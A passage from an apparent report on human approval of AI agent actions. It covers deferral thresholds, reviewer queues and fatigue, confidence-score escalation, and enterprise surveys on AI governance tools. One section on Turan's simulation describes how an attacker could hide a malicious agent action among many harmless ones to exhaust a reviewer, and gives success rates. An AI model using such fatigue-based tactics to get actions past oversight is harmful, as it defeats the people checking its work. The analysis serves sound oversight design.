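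Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object that this specialisation is risky in practice because, if the experts are away, the model has to handle the cases on which its training made it weakest. They therefore train the model and the deferral rule separately.

In these studies, the person makes the decision instead of the model. But at an approval gate, the person usually sees the agent's proposal first, which can anchor their judgment. A company that measures how well its staff decide unaided may therefore overestimate how well they will review the agent's proposals.

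### When reviewers can't take every case

The break-even rule can send people more cases than they have time to review. Early learning-to-defer systems had a similar flaw. Alves and colleagues give the example of a team whose best expert is better than the model and everyone else, so the optimal policy would send that expert every case.

The system estimates the chance that each analyst will judge a case correctly, then assigns all the cases together to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding the number of cases each analyst can take. It can treat a missed fraud as more costly than a false alarm, and a company can change the limits as staff come and go. In tests on fraud alerts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent, but the nine analysts were simulated.

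When review capacity is limited, the company should rank cases by how much loss a review would prevent, not just by how likely they are to be wrong. A $60 refund with a 5 percent chance of being wrong has an expected loss of $3, while a $1,500 refund with a 1 percent chance has an expected loss of $15. Limited capacity also raises the effective cost of a review. If reviewing the most valuable case left out of the queue would have saved $8, giving its place to another case costs the company $8, even if the reviewer's wages come to $1.

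Jarmak advises companies to convert an escalation rate into the number of cases people will receive. If a company's agents take a million actions a month, escalating 1 percent produces 10,000 cases. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, or two full-time jobs. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load, with a separate limit for each level of risk.

Better tools can let the same staff cover more, because the break-even point depends on c ÷ r. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated reviews of applications for US food assistance. In one design, a risk score ranked the cases, and reviewers searched whole categories of information, such as earnings. Each search took 10 minutes and had a 50 percent chance of correcting the errors in that category. In another design, an AI tool pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies.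 Each took 5 minutes to check, and reviewers corrected 80 percent of the real ones.

With these figures, c ÷ r falls by about two thirds. Reviewing by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags. Chohlas-Wood assumed the review times and success rates, and no agency has shown that an AI tool can flag these errors this reliably. The tool also couldn't flag income an applicant never reported, because nothing in the file would show it.

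### How queues change the rule

Reviewers can fall behind even when they have enough time on average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula in which waiting time is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time that reviewers are busy. Suppose one supervisor's reviews take an average of 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Cases wait an average of 10 minutes if the supervisor is busy 50 percent of the time, 90 minutes at 90 percent and more than three hours at 95 percent.

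Each additional case therefore delays every case behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo derive a threshold of θ ÷ (κ × K), where θ is the cost of occupying the reviewer, κ measures how effective review is and K is the loss from a missed error. This has the same form as c ÷ (r × L), but θ rises as the queue grows.

As a result, busy reviewers check less. In one numerical example, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 percent, so reviewers pass drafts they would previously have examined. In the model, this is a sensible response to the queue, though a manager might mistake it for carelessness. The company would have to add reviewers or slow the agents down to restore the lower threshold.

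Missed errors can also return as work for the same people. In another example, Bartolucci and Vivo chose illustrative figures in which AI-assisted tasks took 51 minutes of human time on average, compared with 60 for manual ones, but occasionally needed long repairs. Those repairs made queues longer than with manual work unless the manual team would have been busy more than about 76 percent of the time. They didn't test the model on a real team.

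*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) calculates a different threshold for each queue length. Its system sends a question to an expert if the expected loss from a wrong AI answer exceeds the loss from adding one more case to the queue. The AI's reliability at each confidence level is unknown at first, and the system receives the right answer only for questions it sends to an expert.

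This can trap a system in a mistake. Suppose supervisors review ten refunds that the agent was highly confident about, and all ten are right. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time, this would happen by luck about 35 percent of the time. A company that then stopped reviewing such refunds would never discover the errors. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately low estimate of the AI's accuracy until enough reviews are complete, so the system escalates more cases at first. But they assume the experts are always right.

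### When each review makes the next one worse

Reviewers may also become less accurate as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period and then declines. In one of the paper's curves, accuracy starts at 80 percent, peaks at 95 percent and falls towards 50 percent. Only the cases the person handles add to fatigue in the model.

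In the break-even rule, r then depends on how many cases the reviewer has already seen. Sending an easy case now makes the reviewer more likely to miss a hard one later, so the decision to send it should account for those later errors. Zhang and colleagues trained a system to do this, and it made fewer errors than systems that assumed constant human accuracy. The reviewers were simulated and recovered only between sessions.

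In the database example, a decline like the one among Anthropic's testers, from about 17 percent to 5 percent, would raise the break-even point from 0.29 percent to 1 percent over a session.

Mou and colleagues' system learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session, rather than assuming a particular curve, and can adjust when recent answers turn out to be right or wrong. They cite a study of 197 radiologists whose false alarm rate on mammograms rose from about 17 percent in the early morning to 28 percent in the late morning. Such a change affects f in the rule, so a company that tracked only missed errors would overlook it.

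Another test used real answers from three people who had each labelled 200 images. The system raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points compared with one that ignored time, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. In simulations based on the same people, most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of decline. A company might therefore get much of the benefit by scheduling difficult reviews for the hours when its staff do best.

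### Turan's simulation of an overloaded reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied the idea of fatigue to coding agents. Turan labelled 125 proposed actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and judged 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A guard combining fixed rules with a language model scored each action's risk and sent those above a cutoff to a simulated reviewer.

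Turan set the cost of letting through the worst actions at 50 times the cost of a false alarm. With a perfect reviewer, the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything. Turan then made the reviewer's reliability depend on ℓ, the number of cases already reviewed, and C, the reviewer's capacity:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 cases catches every dangerous action when sent 50 cases or fewer. Each additional case lowers reliability by two percentage points, so it is 80 percent at 60 cases. It reaches 20 percent at 90 cases and stays there.

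| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| 25 | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

With a reviewer capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 90 of the 125 actions and let through about 18 of the 83 dangerous ones. Escalating all 125 let through about 32 dangerous actions. The extra 35 escalations made the result worse because less risky requests used up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

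The harm therefore depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the cases. If the reviewer could start with the riskiest, the first 90 reviews would be the same under both policies. The other 35 actions would then get a 20 percent reliable review instead of none, so escalating everything would be at least as safe. A company could sort refunds this way if the refunds can wait until the afternoon, but a coding agent that needs an answer now can't wait for the rest of the day's requests.

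Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data. Any curve that declines steeply enough would produce a similar result if the cases arrived in the same order, so the simulation shows a possible effect of fatigue but does not establish how many reviews a person can handle. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

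In a separate test, three AI personas only moderately agreed about which of the 125 actions were risky. One labelled 87 of them safe and another labelled 45 safe. Turan had set up one persona to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance, so the result doesn't measure how much human reviewers would disagree. Turan's own labels determined which actions counted as dangerous.

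The simulation also suggests how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a guard that escalated 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When the guard escalated only 26 percent, the reviewer began to tire only after about 100 harmless actions.

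### Whether confidence scores find the errors

Every version of the rule depends on p, which a company can only estimate. Many systems use a score for the AI's confidence instead. This score might be a percentage that the AI states, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Wrong answers should score lower than right ones. If the company uses the score directly as a probability, the score must also be calibrated, meaning, for example, that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time.

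In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested how well such a score selects cases for review. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sorted 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders. Eight versions of the setup were between 68.2 and 70.3 percent accurate, but when Yorke flagged every answer with a score below 0.99, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 percent. The last row of the table follows from the other rows.

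| | Default setup | Model reasons step by step first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 69.6 percent | 68.5 percent |
| Answers flagged for review | 36.0 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Accuracy on answers not flagged | 83.6 percent | 68.7 percent |
| Share of all errors flagged | About 65 percent | 1 or 2 percent |

In the default setup, the score was useful, but it missed about a third of the errors. With step-by-step reasoning, the same cutoff sent almost no cases to a person. A company that changed its prompt this way could lose nearly all of its human review without noticing any real change in accuracy.

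Yorke's software took the score from one position in the model's output. When the model reasoned first, that position could come before the final answer, so the score may have measured confidence in something else. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. A company could easily make the same mistake, and the cutoff would still appear to be working.

Agreement between answers did not reliably indicate a match with the human coders. All eight setups agreed on the label for 908 questions, but that label differed from the human coders' for 191 of them (21 percent). Some questions fit more than one topic, so the model was not necessarily wrong in all 191 cases.

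Newer models' stated confidence also varies in usefulness. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 percent correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5 percent. To meet a target of 76 percent for people and AI together, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6 percent.

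The researchers assumed that reviewers resolve 90 percent of escalated cases correctly. To leave a margin, they aimed for 81 percent when choosing each cutoff. By a rough calculation, if cases were picked at random, people would have had to review just under half of them for either agent. Picking cases by stated confidence therefore reduced the share needing review by less than 10 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by about 19 for Sonnet 5.

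Stated confidence can also be too coarse for the rule. Across the 750 cases, one agent used only five different values. In the database example, the break-even point of 0.056 percent would require an agent to distinguish 99.9 percent confidence from 99.95 percent. Percentile cutoffs like RADAR's don't require such precise probabilities, but they only rank cases against each other.

Turan's guard scored the risk of actions instead of its confidence in an answer, and it had a similar problem. To let no dangerous action through, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones. A stronger model could allow only a few more safe actions without letting a dangerous one through. Turan chose the actions to be hard, so a guard would probably do better on routine work.

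### Testing a cutoff before relying on it

Chatrath and colleagues chose each cutoff using half of the cases and tested it unchanged on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower end of the statistical estimate met the target. If an agent failed, the researchers did not adjust the cutoff and retest it on the same cases, because that could make a poor cutoff look good by chance.

Reviewer accuracy also limits what any cutoff can achieve. If reviewers get 90 percent of escalated cases right and the AI does no better on the cases it keeps, the combined system can't exceed 90 percent, however many cases people see. Chatrath and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest reviewer success rate at which an agent would still qualify. A company could compare that figure with how often its own reviewers catch planted errors.

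As in Utah's prescribing pilots, a clean record proves little when errors are rare. By Lijo's formula, a company would need about 5,400 correct results in a row to be 95 percent confident that the database actions no longer justify the stronger reviewer's time. Someone has to establish the right action in each case rather than rely on an ordinary review, because a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of errors will accept most wrong actions.

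In Lijo's model, too much checking is better than too little when the error rate is uncertain. If an error wastes ten hours and takes five minutes on average to find, overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold can waste 33.5 minutes per task, while underestimating it tenfold wastes 7. But the model assumes reviewers don't tire, so it leaves out the harm that extra reviews do in Turan's simulation.

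The retailer could group refunds by the agent's confidence, investigate a random sample from each group and use the measured error rate as p, rather than treating the confidence itself as a probability. If 6 of 600 sampled refunds in the most confident group were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 1 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.2 percent. The whole range is below the 2.4 percent break-even point for a $60 refund, so software could approve $60 refunds in that group. The break-even point for a $500 refund is 0.29 percent, which is below the whole range, so a supervisor should still review $500 refunds even in the most confident group.

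## What companies allow and which trust tools they buy

Few companies publish approval rules as detailed as Meta's, so most evidence of what companies let AI do on its own comes from surveys. The organisations that run or pay for these surveys usually sell AI products, research or advice. The results don't establish whether companies are moving towards or away from automated approval, but many appear to be automating low-risk actions and leaving other actions to a person.

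### VentureBeat's three surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked companies whether they let agents change production systems based on automated evaluations, without human review. Among companies that use autonomous agents, 75 percent in July and 56 percent in August already allowed some such changes or were building towards it within a year, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026).

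The August survey had 140 respondents:

| Answer in August | All respondents | Companies with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for specific low-risk agents or changes | 27 percent | 32 percent |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 20 percent | 24 percent |
| Expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future | 35 percent | 42 percent |
| Don't use autonomous agents | 16 percent | Not applicable |
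| Unsure | 2 percent | About 2 percent |

The 56 percent therefore combines current practice with plans. A company would count toward it if it let an agent correct spelling on its website without review, even if it required a person's approval for everything else.

The July and August figures are hard to compare because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44 percent of the July group and 53 percent of the August group. The fall also appears among these decision-makers alone, from 88 to 61 percent, so their larger share in August doesn't explain it. But the groups probably differed in other ways. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent from July to August, which is implausibly fast for two similar groups.

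July may also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports 66 percent for June, from 157 respondents. If June's figure also leaves out companies without autonomous agents, the ten-point fall from June to August could be due to chance. If it includes them, the matching August figure is 47 percent and the fall is 19 points. The June question may have been different too. Machine Learning Times says it was about deploying "agent changes", which could mean changes that agents make or new versions of the agents.

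Failures may be one reason the August respondents were more cautious. In August, 61 percent of companies that test agents before release said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer in the past year. However, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, companies that reported such a failure in the July survey were the most likely to remove human review. Companies that release more changes automatically may have more opportunities to fail. Plumb says the data don't establish why the August respondents were more cautious.

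VentureBeat has an interest in the subject because it presented the June results as part of a theme for its VB Transform conference, that companies deploy agents first and add controls later.

### KPMG's figures on high-risk uses

The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reported an even larger shift towards caution among technology companies. The share of technology leaders who had identified high-risk uses where AI may not decide alone rose from 22 to 67 percent in one quarter (Blake, 2026, *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*). By then, all of their companies were deploying agents.

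According to KPMG's summary of the third quarter of 2026, 49 percent of companies across industries "have defined high-risk scenarios where autonomous AI decision-making is prohibited". The share was 43 percent in the first quarter, according to Cybersecurity Dive. KPMG surveyed 204 US leaders in the second quarter, and if the other two surveys were about as large, the six-point rise could be due to chance.

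The technology figures come from a separate, smaller survey. In the second quarter, KPMG questioned 100 US technology leaders at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Chance alone would not produce a 45-point rise with samples of that size, but other answers in this survey have also changed a lot in a single quarter. For example, the share of leaders who said access to cheaper AI models influenced their strategy rose by 40 points.

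Respondents may also interpret the same question differently from one survey to the next. Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025* reports that the share of companies deploying agents appeared to fall from 42 to 26 percent in one quarter. KPMG suggested that leaders had become stricter about what they called an agent. Their understanding of "high-risk" or "autonomous" could shift in the same way. The 67 percent figure is reasonable evidence that such bans are common among large US technology companies, but weak evidence that they tripled in three months.

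A ban on some uses of AI also doesn't show how many decisions go to a person. A bank could forbid AI from making loan decisions and still let AI agents reset thousands of passwords without human approval.

### What KPMG's respondents mean by a human in the loop

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) also asked how companies planned to reduce the risks of agents over the next 6 to 12 months. The most common answer, from 52 percent, was a "human-in-the-loop" model in which a person validates outputs but doesn't oversee each action. KPMG (2025) reported that the share choosing a similarly worded answer rose from 25 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 42 percent in the third.

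This model isn't always strictly human-in-the-loop, because the agent may act before anyone sees its output. If the kitchenware retailer's supervisor approved only the final email to a customer, the agent could already have sent the refund.

Companies also doubt that their staff have the skills to oversee agents. In the 2026 survey, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills, such as judgment and knowing when to escalate, among the biggest challenges in deploying agents.

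In the same survey, 43 percent of respondents said their company overrides an AI output when a confidence or quality score falls below a limit, and 29 percent said it does so when a case exceeds a predefined risk threshold. A third said their company decides case by case without formal criteria. Cutoffs are thus common, but Yorke's experiment showed that changing the prompt can make one nearly useless.

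KPMG presents stronger governance as a reason companies can expand their use of agents. That may be true, but KPMG also sells advice on AI governance.

### Avanade's survey of 3,600 decision-makers

A survey reported in November suggests much wider automation. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports that, across five types of AI, 54 to 59 percent of respondents said their teams' systems could act without routine review or finish whole processes without human approval. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Gadgets Magazine's *79 percent of APAC firms say AI spending is too incremental* (2026) attributes the survey to Avanade, a technology consultancy.

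The question covered much more than agents. One of the five types was robotic process automation, software that repeats scripted steps, such as copying invoice details from one system to another. It can run without approval and without making any judgments. The figures also combine systems that act within set rules with systems that complete a whole process on their own. Managers described their own teams, and some may not have known exactly what their software could do.

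Eighty-seven percent of respondents wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control how their organisation uses AI, and the same proportion wanted AI initiatives authorised faster. These answers mostly concern permission to start using AI, so they don't show that companies want people to approve more of the AI's actions. A company could approve new projects faster and still require a supervisor to check every payment.

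Avanade's chief executive used the results to argue that most companies use AI to improve business models that AI should replace. Avanade is a consultancy that helps companies redesign their operations, so it would benefit if they agreed.

An earlier survey found more restraint. Fortune (2025) reports that Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 leaders in July 2025 for Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Forty-three percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised or less important work. The two surveys asked different questions, and leaders can distrust agents and still let some of them act without review, so the difference in results doesn't measure a change over time.

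### EY's surveys and AWS's interviews

EY, another accounting and consulting firm, has published two surveys on the gap between adoption and control. In March, EY (2026) reported that 85 percent of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting. The word "exhaustive" makes this result less striking, since a company can vet its AI carefully without vetting it exhaustively. The survey also found that 52 percent of AI initiatives run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight.

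In September, EY concluded from a survey of senior AI executives that companies' use of autonomous systems was outpacing their processes and controls. The two surveys covered different groups, so they don't show a trend. EY sells assurance and technology risk services, which companies have a reason to buy if they have a governance gap.

*AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. At Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, data chief Rafael Cavalcanti built a classification tree with three questions: whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. The answers together determine the project's risk level and its set of controls.

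AWS advises companies to start with human approval, give an agent more autonomy once it has proved reliable, and keep the option of reducing that autonomy again. Some of the organisations it interviewed still used reviews designed for six-month projects. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it, much as some users of coding agents turn off prompts that slow them down. AWS sells the computing services that agents run on, and it chose which examples to publish.

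### What the tools do

Companies can buy tools for five different jobs. One product may do several of them.

| Job | What the tool does | Example at the kitchenware retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | Keeps an inventory of the AI systems in use | Discovers that the marketing team has connected an agent to customer orders |
| Controlling access | Limits the data, tools and models an agent can use | Stops the refund agent from reading staff pay records |
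| Checking actions | Allows, changes or blocks actions while the agent runs | Blocks a refund to an unfamiliar account |
| Evaluating outputs | Tests an agent before release or grades its work | Runs a new version of the agent on 500 old claims |
| Keeping records | Saves evidence of actions, rules and approvals | Shows which rule allowed a disputed refund |

Only some of these tools can replace a human approver. An action checker can replace a supervisor at an approval gate, and an evaluation tool can replace the person who approves new versions before release. The retailer would need an inventory, access limits and records however it approved refunds.

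Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market* (2025) describes three types of guardian agent: reviewers check outputs, monitors track actions for a person or another AI to follow up, and protectors can change or block actions. A company buying "guardian agents" could therefore get monitors that report to a person, which support human oversight, as well as protectors that block actions by themselves, which are a form of automated trust.

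Governance platforms cover an even wider range. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) recommends that they include an AI inventory, automatic enforcement of policies while systems run, and tools for collecting evidence. It reports that in a survey of 360 organisations, those with such a platform were 3.4 times as likely to achieve highly effective AI governance. Companies that already manage AI well may be more likely to buy a platform, so this doesn't show that the platforms caused the difference.

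Access limits were common before the latest surveys. At the end of 2025, KPMG found that 60 percent of 130 leaders restricted agents' access to sensitive data unless a person oversaw it. But in another VentureBeat survey, 22 of 37 companies that enforced agents' permissions still had agents sharing credentials. If two agents use the same login, the login's activity record may not show which of them acted.

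Many companies use the tools that come with their main AI platform, which VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* calls the current defaults. A company that uses a built-in checker may never buy a separate one, so sales of specialist products can understate how much companies rely on automated checks. About six in ten companies planned to change or add suppliers within a year in each of five areas of agent control, according to VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout*.

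### Gartner's spending estimates

In August, Gartner (2026) estimated how much companies would spend on products for securing AI in 2026 and forecast spending for 2027:

| Category | 2026 estimate | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million |
| AI gateways, which manage traffic to AI models | $251 million | $429 million |
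| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |
| Total | $2,835 million | $4,783 million |

The 2026 column is partly a projection too, because Gartner published it with four months of the year left. Gartner forecasts almost $7.7 billion for 2028. Nearly half of the 2026 total falls under "Other", which Gartner's announcement doesn't break down.

In February, Gartner forecast that spending on AI governance would reach $492 million in 2026, almost 80 percent more than its August estimate for governance platforms and more than its August forecast for 2027. The two figures may cover different products, or Gartner may have revised its view. February's forecast of just over $1 billion by 2030 also implies slower growth, about 19 percent a year, compared with 68 percent between 2026 and 2027 in the August figures.

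The categories overlap in what they do. A gateway may control which models employees can use, and a governance platform may block an action that breaks company policy. Adding February's governance figure to August's total would therefore probably count some spending twice.

Gartner's forecast for guardian agents is the least certain. In June 2025, it predicted they would account for at least 10 to 15 percent of "agentic AI markets" by 2030, but did not give the size of those markets. At the time, only 28 percent of 147 IT leaders in a Gartner poll had deployed any agents. Gartner argued that people could not keep up with fast-moving systems of many agents and that companies would need "automated trust, risk and security controls".

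None of these figures separates action checkers from other products. They also leave out the wages of human reviewers, so they can't show whether companies are shifting money from people to software.

### Investment, certification and insurance

Investors expect demand to grow. The Datatech Times reports that Island raised $400 million for "agentic security" at a valuation of $6.4 billion. The $400 million exceeds Gartner's August estimate for all spending on AI governance platforms in 2026. However, customers may buy less than investors expect.

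Gartner expects large cybersecurity companies to buy start-ups that specialise in AI application security and usage control. If a buyer then included the start-up's checker in a larger package, it would be harder to tell how many customers wanted the checker itself.

KPMG (2026) reported that banks put 69 percent of their AI budgets into risk and compliance, 11 points above the average across industries. The 69 percent is more plausibly the share of banks that included risk and compliance among their AI investments, since the literal reading implies that the average company spends 58 percent of its AI budget on risk and compliance.

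Certification could create steadier demand, because a company would have to keep its controls in place to keep its certificate. Gartner recommends that governance platforms support ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate for a company's management system doesn't measure a checker's catch rate, and a company could hold one whether people or software approved its agents' actions. Certification would mainly encourage companies to buy inventories and record-keeping tools.

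Many companies are not yet ready to be certified. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 38 percent of organisations have an AI governance programme and that 75 percent had an AI failure in the past year. BSI sells certification, so it benefits if companies take these figures seriously. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 US business leaders and found that 78 percent were not fully confident they could pass an independent AI governance audit within 90 days, though some of them were fairly confident.

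Insurance could affect the choice between people and software more directly. Suppose an insurer covered the retailer's losses from wrong refunds only if a person approved every payment above $500. To stay covered, the retailer would have to keep supervisors for those payments even if an automated checker caught more errors. If the insurer required only tamper-proof logs, the retailer could automate every approval and remain covered. The conditions in actual policies and the revenue vendors report in their filings would therefore be better evidence of demand than leaders' statements about their plans.

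### Whether checkers replace reviewers or support them

Companies might buy checkers to replace reviewers or to help reviewers they still require. VentureBeat's August survey offers some support for the idea that they want to help reviewers. Thirty percent of Plumb's respondents expected human review workflows to be the reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, while 26 percent chose tools for monitoring live systems and 21 percent chose automated evaluation. The lead for human review was too small to be statistically meaningful, and the question was about growth, not where companies spend most. But companies about to drop their reviewers would have little reason to invest in review workflows.

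The evidence that automated checks are replacing human review is strongest for low-risk work. About a third of VentureBeat's respondents with autonomous agents let some production changes through without review, and Meta has merged hundreds of thousands of code changes that way. Coding agents that use automated approval by default will probably make this more common, including at companies that never formally decided to allow it.

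Leaders expect people's role to change further. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61 percent of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people providing oversight. Seventy-five percent agreed that people working with agents create more value than automation alone. A leader could hold both views by expecting people to supervise agents (on the loop) instead of approving their actions (in the loop). Deloitte sells consulting on this kind of change, and a four-year expectation is weak evidence of what companies will do.

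Companies can also automate a growing share of approvals without removing any reviewers. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week and its staff review 2,000 of them, people review 20 percent. If the agents' work triples and staff still review 2,000, that share falls to less than 7 percent. The company could truthfully report in one survey that it had kept all its human reviewers and in another that software now approves most of its agents' actions.
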